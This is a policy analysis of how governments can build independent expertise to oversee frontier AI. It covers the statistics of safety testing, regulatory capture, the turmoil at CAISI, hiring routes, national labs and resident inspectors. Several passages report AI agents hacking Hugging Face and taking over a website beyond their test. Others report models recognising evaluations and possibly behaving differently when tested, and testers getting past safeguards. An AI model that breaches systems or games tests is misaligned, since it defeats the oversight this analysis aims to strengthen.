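Outsiders cannot be sure which incidents OpenAI has formally reported. In early September, when asked about a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had taken over, a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and Hennis both connected that report with the website. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the website. The spokesman may have been referring to the earlier report on the hack. The Commission could resolve the question by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with sensitive details removed.

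The quality of the information also depended on who supplied it. On 29 July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long technical account with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, since its business is hosting AI models and it could analyse the attack itself. A hospital might not have noticed that the intruder was an AI agent, and officials would then have relied almost entirely on OpenAI for information.

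### What 300 clean trials prove

Usually no victim can provide a second account, so officials have only the developer's test results. Suppose a system card reports that a model did nothing dangerous in 300 trials. An official can estimate an upper limit on how often the model would behave dangerously by using the rule of three, the statistical shortcut that also gives the 0.3% limit for 1,000 failed attacks.

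1. Let p be the chance of a dangerous act in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a model does nothing dangerous in 300 trials, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous behavior is about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. A model that did something dangerous once in every hundred attempts would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049), and a model with a higher rate would have a smaller chance. The true rate could be far lower than 1%, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

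Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often people use the model and how much harm each act would do. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a single such act. That may be practical for short questions, but hardly for agents that work for hours at a time.

The rule also assumes that the trials were independent and resembled real use, and that the developer reported all of them. An official would have to ask about each assumption.

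**How did the developer choose the trials?** Three hundred trials may consist of ten situations repeated 30 times each. If the model always behaves the same way in the same situation, the developer has tested only ten cases. The upper limit on the share of situations that could lead to a dangerous act is then about 26%.

**Did the developer report every batch?** Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and the developer runs ten batches of 300 trials, perhaps adjusting the model slightly between them. There is about a 40% chance that at least one batch will show no failures, and a system card that described only that batch would be accurate but misleading. Officials can prevent this by asking the developer to register its tests before running them, as medical researchers do with drug trials.

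Officials should ask how the developer defined a dangerous act. An agent might find a password and not use it, or try to break into a server and fail, and a lenient definition would count both as safe. If another AI model graded the results, officials should also ask how often people checked its grades.

Test results depend on how hard the testers try. AISI's team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a ChatGPT model, so a tester who stopped after one hour might have reported that the safeguards held. To measure what a model can do, testers have to give it good tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, and they often have to turn off its safeguards. The most informative tests can therefore also be the most dangerous to run. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure its models' real abilities.

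**Did the model suspect a test?** *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the result can still be useful. But suppose a model suspected a test in 270 of the 300 trials, and would never do anything dangerous when it did. Only the other 30 trials would show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper limit on how often it acts dangerously in those situations would be about 10%.

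Testers usually check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Officials can check this reasoning only if the developer gives them the transcripts, and a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Küsters adds that even if the reasoning reveals a problem in one transcript, a company needs a system to flag such problems across millions of them.

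Carmakers have exploited the same weakness in testing. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, but the remedy is similar. Officials need to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, so the AI Office was right to ask how providers monitor use. Getting access to records of ordinary use will be difficult, because they belong to the developers and many contain customers' private conversations.

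### What Boeing told its regulator

Unlike most AI officials, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had engineers, long experience and the power to keep a product out of use. It still approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding a system that helped cause two crashes, which killed 346 people.

The Boeing employees who did much of the certification work knew the aircraft in far more detail than the FAA's staff, and repeating everything they did would have been wasteful. The FAA initially kept some responsibility for the new flight control software, MCAS, but later delegated approval of the software to Boeing.

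MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing originally designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had sent to the FAA still gave the old figure. The software relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again and again.

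Boeing had other information that the FAA did not see. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the tail moved unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Partly as a result, airline pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of how MCAS worked and so could not judge it independently.

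The FAA did not immediately make better decisions once it had better information. After the first 737 MAX crash, it estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash happened before Boeing had finished.

The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and took back inspecting each new one before delivery. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time it was triggered. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to approve each employee who works on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who put pressure on them. Congress kept the system of delegation but restricted its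 use for important new features that the FAA had not yet reviewed. In 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final inspections.

The FAA's reviewers had an accurate description of an earlier version, from before the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Officials who test AI models before release can face a similar problem. A developer can keep training a model after AISI has tested it, or connect it to new tools, and the earlier results may then no longer apply. Officials should ask what has changed since their test, and a law could require developers to tell them without being asked.

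But the comparison with Boeing fails, in part because the FAA already had the power to approve aircraft and delegated some of it. No American or British agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, and the EU can restrict a model but does not license each one in advance. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the 2020 reforms would first have to create an approval process.

Aviation officials also had better tools than AI officials do. An FAA engineer who knew the right figure could have calculated how a 2.5-degree movement would affect the aircraft, but nobody can calculate how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that aircraft inspectors do not face.

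The last difference is who investigates after an accident. Public investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia recovered the flight recorders from both crashes and published their own findings. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held most of the relevant records and wrote the main account of what its models had done. METR also published an investigation, but no public body was responsible for examining OpenAI's records and publicly explaining what had gone wrong.

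## Does public expertise stay independent of companies and politicians?

A public investigator could have improved on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach only if they were free to contradict the company and, if necessary, the government. Publicly employed experts can lose that freedom through regulatory capture, in which they come to serve the companies they oversee, often by seeing problems as those companies do. They can also lose it through political control, in which elected officials and their aides decide what the experts study and publish.

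### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, when he argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and benefit most from it. Dickinson also draws on Mancur Olson's work on interest groups, which helps explain why. Suppose a safety rule would cost three developers $100 million each and would be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The total cost and benefit are equal, but each developer has a strong reason to hire lawyers to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone else stands to gain enough to campaign for it.

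Stigler was describing agencies that set prices and decide who may enter a market. AISI and CAISI do neither. A captured testing institute might instead word its findings mildly or leave awkward questions out of its tests, and its staff might not notice they were doing it.

Public expertise may become less independent when people move between AI developers and government. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Several of AISI's leaders also came from developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025.

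Research on other professions gives mixed evidence about such moves. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private practice had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

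AI testers could feel both pressures. Breaking through a model's safeguards in six hours demonstrates a skill that developers pay for, so ambition may encourage testers to find more faults. But ambition gives them much less reason to say publicly that a possible future employer should not have released the model.

### Informational capture

In a 2010 article, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for the excessive use of information to gain control over regulatory decisions. Companies can do this without offering officials jobs, lying or concealing anything. American agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore one. A company therefore has little to lose by sending more material, however technical. Public interest groups cannot afford specialists to read it all, so they drop out, and officials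 end up hearing mainly from companies.

Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 air pollution standards issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Industry filed about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had been in touch with it more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups had. This is good evidence that officials heard mostly from industry, but weaker evidence of capture, because companies may simply have known most about their own factories. Proving capture would require showing that more equal participation would have led to better standards for the public.

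A large volume of comments can burden an agency, whoever writes them. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. Comments on that scale usually come mostly from organised campaigns among the public, so their number is a poor measure of industry's influence, but handling them leaves staff less time to check the science.

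Industry and university researchers both comment on technical guidance about AI. In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, responded to the American institute's draft on the misuse of AI models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered the centre the researchers' own findings on how reliable AI agents are. Because this guidance is voluntary, companies have little reason to overwhelm the agency with comments. The danger that they will do so will be greater when the rules are binding, such as a legal definition of an adequate safety test.

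Officials who oversee frontier AI may depend on companies even when the companies send them few documents. The agency that regulated air pollution could put its own instruments outside a factory, but AISI needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse next time. Suppose AISI found a serious weakness a week before a launch. It could lose access to the developer's next model if it published the finding, and outsiders would not know if it left the finding out.

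AISI's record is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that its American counterpart found. But companies usually want to hear about faults they can fix. Better evidence of independence would be AISI publishing a conclusion that a developer disputed, and then getting access to that developer's next model.

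### Lobbyists, shares and gifts

Developers can also influence the politicians who receive the experts' findings. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted about 3,400 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, or more than six for each of the 535 members of Congress. About a fifth of them, or more than one per member, worked for the technology industry. The count is three years old and includes people who lobbied on many other subjects too. Anthropic has since increased its lobbying, hired firms with ties to both parties, and given a board seat to Chris Liddell, an official from President Trump's first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

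Financial interests are easier to remove than personal views or industry ties. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after becoming AISI's chair, so he could no longer profit from a favourable report on the company. The sale did not change his views on AI or his ties to the industry, and any rule that excluded people for such views or ties would exclude most people who understand AI.

Gifts to an institution can also weaken its independence. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged resources to a new British biosecurity lab. The lab may do valuable work that the government would not otherwise have paid for. But if its experiments come to depend on the companies' models or computing, its managers will have reason to hesitate before criticising either company. The government can reduce this risk by making sure the lab could keep running without the donors.

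The British government wants more from developers than access for testing. In February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers who hope for a company's investment may not welcome a harsh report on its models, even if nobody at the company complains.

### The case for hiring from industry

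The common claim that only people from developers know the work is nearly true of training frontier models, since hardly anyone else can afford to do it, but it is less true of testing them. Xander Davies came to AISI from Harvard, and non-profits such as METR have trained their own testers. Still, an institute that excluded everyone with industry experience would have few people who could tell when a developer's explanation of its training was incomplete. It would then rely more on the company's account, so the company could more easily capture it by controlling the information it received.

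Where experts go next may matter more to their independence than where they came from. A former OpenAI researcher who stays in government for ten years has little to gain from pleasing the company, while someone who plans to join it in six months has more to gain, even if they have never worked there. Tabakovic and Wollmann found this pattern among patent examiners.

A ban on joining a developer soon after leaving would address this problem, but it would make it harder for institutes to recruit people for short "tours of duty". A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would lose most of that for each year of waiting. A narrower rule could require staff to stop working on a company's models as soon as they discuss a job with it, and bar them from representing the company to their old institute for a year or two. This would remove the clearest conflicts of interest without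 driving away many recruits, although staff would still be tempted to please companies that might hire them.

### CAISSI in 2026

The American centre's troubles in 2026 came mainly from politicians. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it had picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

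Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his job, so a general objection to industry experience cannot explain Burns's dismissal. Transformer attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. One could defend it as a precaution against industry capture, since Burns had worked for a company whose models the centre tests. But if Transformer is right, the dismissal made matters worse, because Anthropic now has grounds to doubt that the centre will treat its models like other companies'.

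In May the department removed a section of its website on the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. On 2 June President Trump signed an order allowing developers to submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing, according to the Brennan Center. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to measure models' hacking ability. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

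Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Raman had already been assessing candidates for the permanent job, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He was still acting director in November.

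Members of Congress had begun to object before then. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", although ABC News dates lawmakers' questions about the missing reports to August. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 13 August. He cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors, and asked why it had done so and why it had blocked the centre's assessments.

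In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is correct, Budd had addressed his letter to two people who were already helping to run the centre. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

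### What the centre stopped publishing

NIST lists several publications from after the centre was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its research, so ABC News's statement that it had stopped is too broad. In July the centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's own analysis of that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites the centre's assessment.

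The centre has also continued to publish guidance. In October it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that escape control, including notifying the government. It defines an incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in much more clearly than the American state laws do, because it does not require a particular amount of harm or any deception. On 24 November the centre published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The public has 90 days to comment.

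Separate reports on American models are missing. The centre's predecessor and AISI published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but the model assessments on NIST's list since then all seem to concern Chinese companies. The June instruction may therefore have done more to prevent new reports on American models than to end an existing series.

Some results for American models still reach the public as comparisons. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 21% on a test of building cyberattacks, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre also checked Z.ai's claim that its model ranked between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. On a software test that the centre had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an older version of Opus. Lawmakers need this kind of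 independent judgement, but it is unclear whether the centre could publish an equally blunt correction of an American developer.

Results on propaganda and censorship have disappeared too. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to test whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained that the latest assessments left this out, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. Security is a good reason to withhold details of how a model breaks into networks, but it is much harder to see how publishing a model's answers about Tiananmen Square would be dangerous.

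### Loss of independence or greater influence

Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If that happened, political control would also be a form of capture, because companies could lobby politicians instead of having to persuade the testers. Transformer reports that several business leaders were among those competing for the president's attention when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June.

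The episode is also the best argument for moving the centre closer to the White House. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before the restriction, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but this apparently had little effect on the decision. The centre's experts were fairly independent, but the people in charge could ignore them. A White House official told The Information that the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

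Britain's AISI has influence in government and still publishes its findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI is subject to political direction, and when ministers renamed it in 2025, they said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Both readings of CAISI's move could be partly right, since its staff may have more say in private while the public learns less about American models. But greater influence is mostly a prediction, whereas a director has already been dismissed and results are already missing, so for now the evidence better supports a loss of independence. That reading would become less convincing if the centre published a critical report on an American model, or if the administration visibly changed a decision because of the centre's tests.

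### Which protections the three bodies have

Several legal protections could make it harder for companies or politicians to control public experts. At the three main bodies, more of these protections apply to individual staff than to the institution itself.

| Protection | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for its head | None in law | None in law | None in law |
| Duty to publish findings | None | None | None for model evaluations |
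| Conflict-of-interest rules | Civil service rules | Criminal law bars staff from matters affecting their own finances | Staff must declare conflicts and stand aside |
| Cooling-off period | Staff may need permission for a new job for up to two years | Limits on lobbying former colleagues, some of them permanent | Staff must declare new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid some |
| Separate funding | No, paid by its department | No, paid by Congress through NIST | No, paid by the Commission |

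A fixed term, once the obvious remedy for what happened to Burns, would now protect an American director much less. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The administration has also reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will, as Caputo explains. Britain and the EU could still give the heads of their bodies secure terms. In the United States, a congressional office would be better protected from the president, though it would still be open to political attack, as the charge of bias against OTA shows.

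Congress could at least write the centre's duties into law, since the administration can currently drop or reassign them. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would do this and order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, because Commerce's main job of promoting economic growth could conflict with judging whether American products are dangerous. The EU AI Office faces a similar tension because it both promotes European AI and enforces the rules.

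Separate funding would make it harder to punish an institute by cutting its budget. CAISSI is particularly exposed to such cuts. According to Transformer, $5 million of its roughly $15 million this year comes from a loan. A levy on developers could provide a steadier income, and the EU already charges large online platforms for their supervision under another law. If the levy were compulsory, developers could not use it to reward a lenient tester, as they can when they choose which private assessor to pay.

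A legal duty to publish test results looks like the most useful protection against pressure from both companies and politicians. If the law required a summary of every test within, say, 90 days of a model's release, developers could not negotiate to keep results unpublished, nor could a minister quietly order it. Officials would need to withhold details that might help attackers, and a government could abuse that exception by classifying embarrassing results. Classified testing under the June order already makes this possible. The law could limit the abuse by requiring even secret tests to appear on a public list with the model's name, the date and the kind of risk examined, so Congress would know which results to ask for.

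## Which ways of building in-house expertise work?

A duty to publish test results is of little use to a public body that has nobody to run the tests. Governments can get such people in several ways, some of which have been used in other industries for decades. Hardly any government has tried them for frontier AI, so much of the evidence comes from the regulation of nuclear plants, banks and drugs.

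### Hiring outside the ordinary rules

An American agency normally has to advertise a post, score and rank all applicants, and give preference to veterans. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for a think tank close to President Trump, describes two ways around these rules. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, allows it for technical AI posts until 2028. The excepted service exempts categories of posts from most of the usual procedures, so a manager can recruit a particular person.

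Direct hire probably saves about 15 days at most. OPM's standard timetable for filling a post is 80 days, including about 15 for scoring applications. In practice the average has been about 100 days, so skipping the whole scoring step would cut it to about 85. An agency must still interview candidates, check their backgrounds and wait for them to leave their old jobs. Direct hire also lets CAISI make several appointments from one advertisement, without ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference.

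The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if OPM approves, which would bring the total to $244,000 or $292,800. But a separate limit caps total pay at $250,600. The table compares both figures with $500,000 because Salvador and colleagues report that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns slightly more than that.

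| | Ordinary route | Special route |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of applicants | Required | None under direct hire |
| Time to hire | About 100 days | About 85 days (estimate) |
| Top pay | $195,200 | $250,600 with bonuses |
| Share of a $500,000 industry salary | 39% | 50% |

OPM could let agencies pay above the limit for some AI posts through "critical position pay". Salvador and colleagues also want Congress to let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon already can for other experts. Twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, equal to CAISI's entire budget.

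These routes have brought people in before. Between October 2023 and July 2024, the Biden administration hired more than 200 specialists in AI and related fields. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and the cuts fell heavily on recent recruits, who have little job protection. By June 2026 OPM was recruiting again with shared job postings and technology programmes that Biden's officials had also used (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). Hiring quickly does little to build lasting expertise if the next administration dismisses the recruits.

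Exchanges with universities avoid part of the pay problem. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a researcher from a university or non-profit for up to two years, extendable by two more, and the two employers can share the cost. The researcher keeps their existing job and gives up little. CAISI has invited guest researchers and non-profit partners as well as ordinary applicants. An AI professor on loan can supply contributory expertise without depending on a developer for a salary, but may still hope for a research grant from one.

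The Act does not cover companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for private-sector staff, and Salvador and colleagues propose extending it to AI posts across government. That would give government access to the people with the most recent experience of training frontier models. But an engineer on loan from a developer could not credibly examine models made by that developer or its competitors, so a testing body could use such people mainly as teachers.

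### Fellows and reservists

A fellowship gives a public office a technical expert, and someone else usually pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and about 4,000 people have held its fellowships in Congress and the agencies. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Horizon, which began in 2022 and focuses on emerging technologies such as AI, has placed dozens of people in Congress, agencies and think tanks.

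It is harder to say how many stayed, because the three programmes have no common way of counting former fellows who leave government but remain in the field, such as those who join a think tank or a company's policy team. No one has measured whether offices with fellows make better technical judgements either. There are encouraging individual cases, such as Rush Holt, the physicist who kept trying to revive OTA. He first worked in Congress as a science fellow in 1982 and was elected to the House 16 years later.

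The usual objection to these fellowships is about who funds them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund six AAAS fellows working on AI in Congress. Critics feared that the foundation's money would shift attention from present harms to catastrophic risks, and that the companies' money would make Congress friendlier to industry.

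Defenders reply that fellows take instructions from the office they work in, and that donors do not choose the office. That is a fair answer to the charge that donors give orders, but donors can still influence who becomes a fellow. Public funding would remove most of this problem. A hundred fellows at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, about two-thirds of OTA's last budget, before adjusting for inflation. Until Congress funds the fellows, offices can disclose who pays them and keep them away from bills that directly affect their sponsors.

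The US Tech Force already uses public money. OPM announced it in December 2025 as a programme of 1,000 technical fellows at a time, serving for one or two years in teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies. Managers from the private sector lead the teams, and each agency pays its own fellows. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries. That implies total salaries of $150 million a year for a full cohort, or about $150,000 per fellow.

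More than 35,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in the first month, but it had only about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). A lack of applicants is probably not the main reason for the shortfall, since about 70 people expressed interest for every engineer hired, unless very few of them were qualified. Agencies' budgets or slow procedures seem more likely reasons. Most of the 500 will probably work on government software, which needs different skills from judging a frontier model. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has hinted at tracks for particular departments. A track for testing AI models would make the programme more useful to overseers.

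Fellows also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Representative James Walkinshaw has proposed a faster path from federal technology fellowships to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Suppose an agency has 30 fellows on staggered two-year terms, so that 15 leave each year. If it gives permanent jobs to a third of those who leave, it gains five experienced people a year and could have as many permanent experts as fellows after six years. If it keeps nobody, the average team member will always have been there for only about a year. The US Digital Corps, an older two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The number who stay in government will be a useful early sign of how well the Tech Force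 might retain its own people.

Salvador and colleagues also propose a part-time Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of all working days. A Pentagon pilot would cost $100 million for pay and security clearances. The reserve could supply a cyber expert within days of a break-in, which would ease the shortage of time. But conflict-of-interest law also applies to part-time officials, so the reservists with the most relevant knowledge would often have to stay out of the most important cases. A reservist who worked for OpenAI, for example, could not help decide whether to restrict OpenAI's next model.

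### A national laboratory

The government could also put its experts in an organisation outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which is a laboratory that a university, non-profit or company runs for one government agency under a long-term contract. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA in this way. The Commerce Department would sponsor the new laboratory, which would develop ways to test models, evaluate new models and advise on export controls.

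The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and hire faster because its staff would not be federal employees. The Federation says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times. A laboratory could probably match the first group's pay but not the second's. The Federation hopes that the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results would attract senior people, and points out that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at far lower pay.

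A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, including computers and buildings, which is too little for a laboratory to compete with AI companies on pay. At AISI's cost of about $350,000 per employee, $130 million would support about 370 people.

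The laboratory would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department announced its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it 17 months later. If the laboratory were proposed today, it would probably not be able to help until 2028.

These centres have a long and mostly good record, but the Federation lists some problems. The Energy Department's closer supervision of its laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement, agencies have renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and some centres have drifted from their original purpose. They are also exposed to budget cuts, and JPL has laid off staff several times since 2024. The Commerce Department could not dismiss the laboratory's scientists individually, as it can its own officials, but it could refuse to renew the contract or to release a report.

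A laboratory would supply people and computing, but it would not create a right to see anything a developer wanted to withhold. The government would also still need its own experts, because federal rules require the sponsor to know enough to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation therefore wants a stronger CAISI to oversee it.

### A new agency

Only a regulator could combine experts with the power to act on what they find. The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data. They reject a cheaper alternative modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers finance and which writes and enforces rules for them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed this alternative in the summer of 2026, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces federal laws under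 the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision, and that an AI version without such laws and supervision would be self-regulation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards and send its own examiners to check every developer. Private verifiers would join later, once their market was strong enough to resist capture. This reverses the order in Ball's plan for private governance. Officials would gain some experience examining developers before they had to judge whether private verifiers were doing it well.

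The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long it takes to build a new agency. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and by the autumn of 2012 it had nearly 1,000 staff. It took over some staff and duties from existing agencies, which a frontier AI agency could do only on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's employees, which shows that a later government may not let experts use the authority a statute gives them.

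### Inspectors who work on site

An agency's staff can learn things on a company's premises that they would not find in its reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each site normally has at least two. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and must not warn the staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read the log of faults. If they find a serious problem, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

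This arrangement mainly addresses the shortage of information, but it also saves time because an inspector can look into a fault on the day it occurs. Inspectors still have to understand what they see, however. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on.

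Large American banks have resident examiners too, and their record is also mixed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. About 100 federal examiners were working at the bank, but none in that office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of routine reports to its regulator. Working on site did not help the examiners find a risk that the bank had not described and that they had not thought to look for.

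Inspectors who spend years at one company may also grow attached to its staff, which makes capture more likely. Rotation limits this attachment. The NRC has generally moved resident inspectors after at most seven years at a site, and the regulator of national banks has moved lead examiners at the largest banks after five. A newcomer has no friendships with the staff and is more likely to question a recurring alarm. Inspectors who expect a successor to read their files also have a reason not to overlook faults. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job with the bank for a year after leaving the government.

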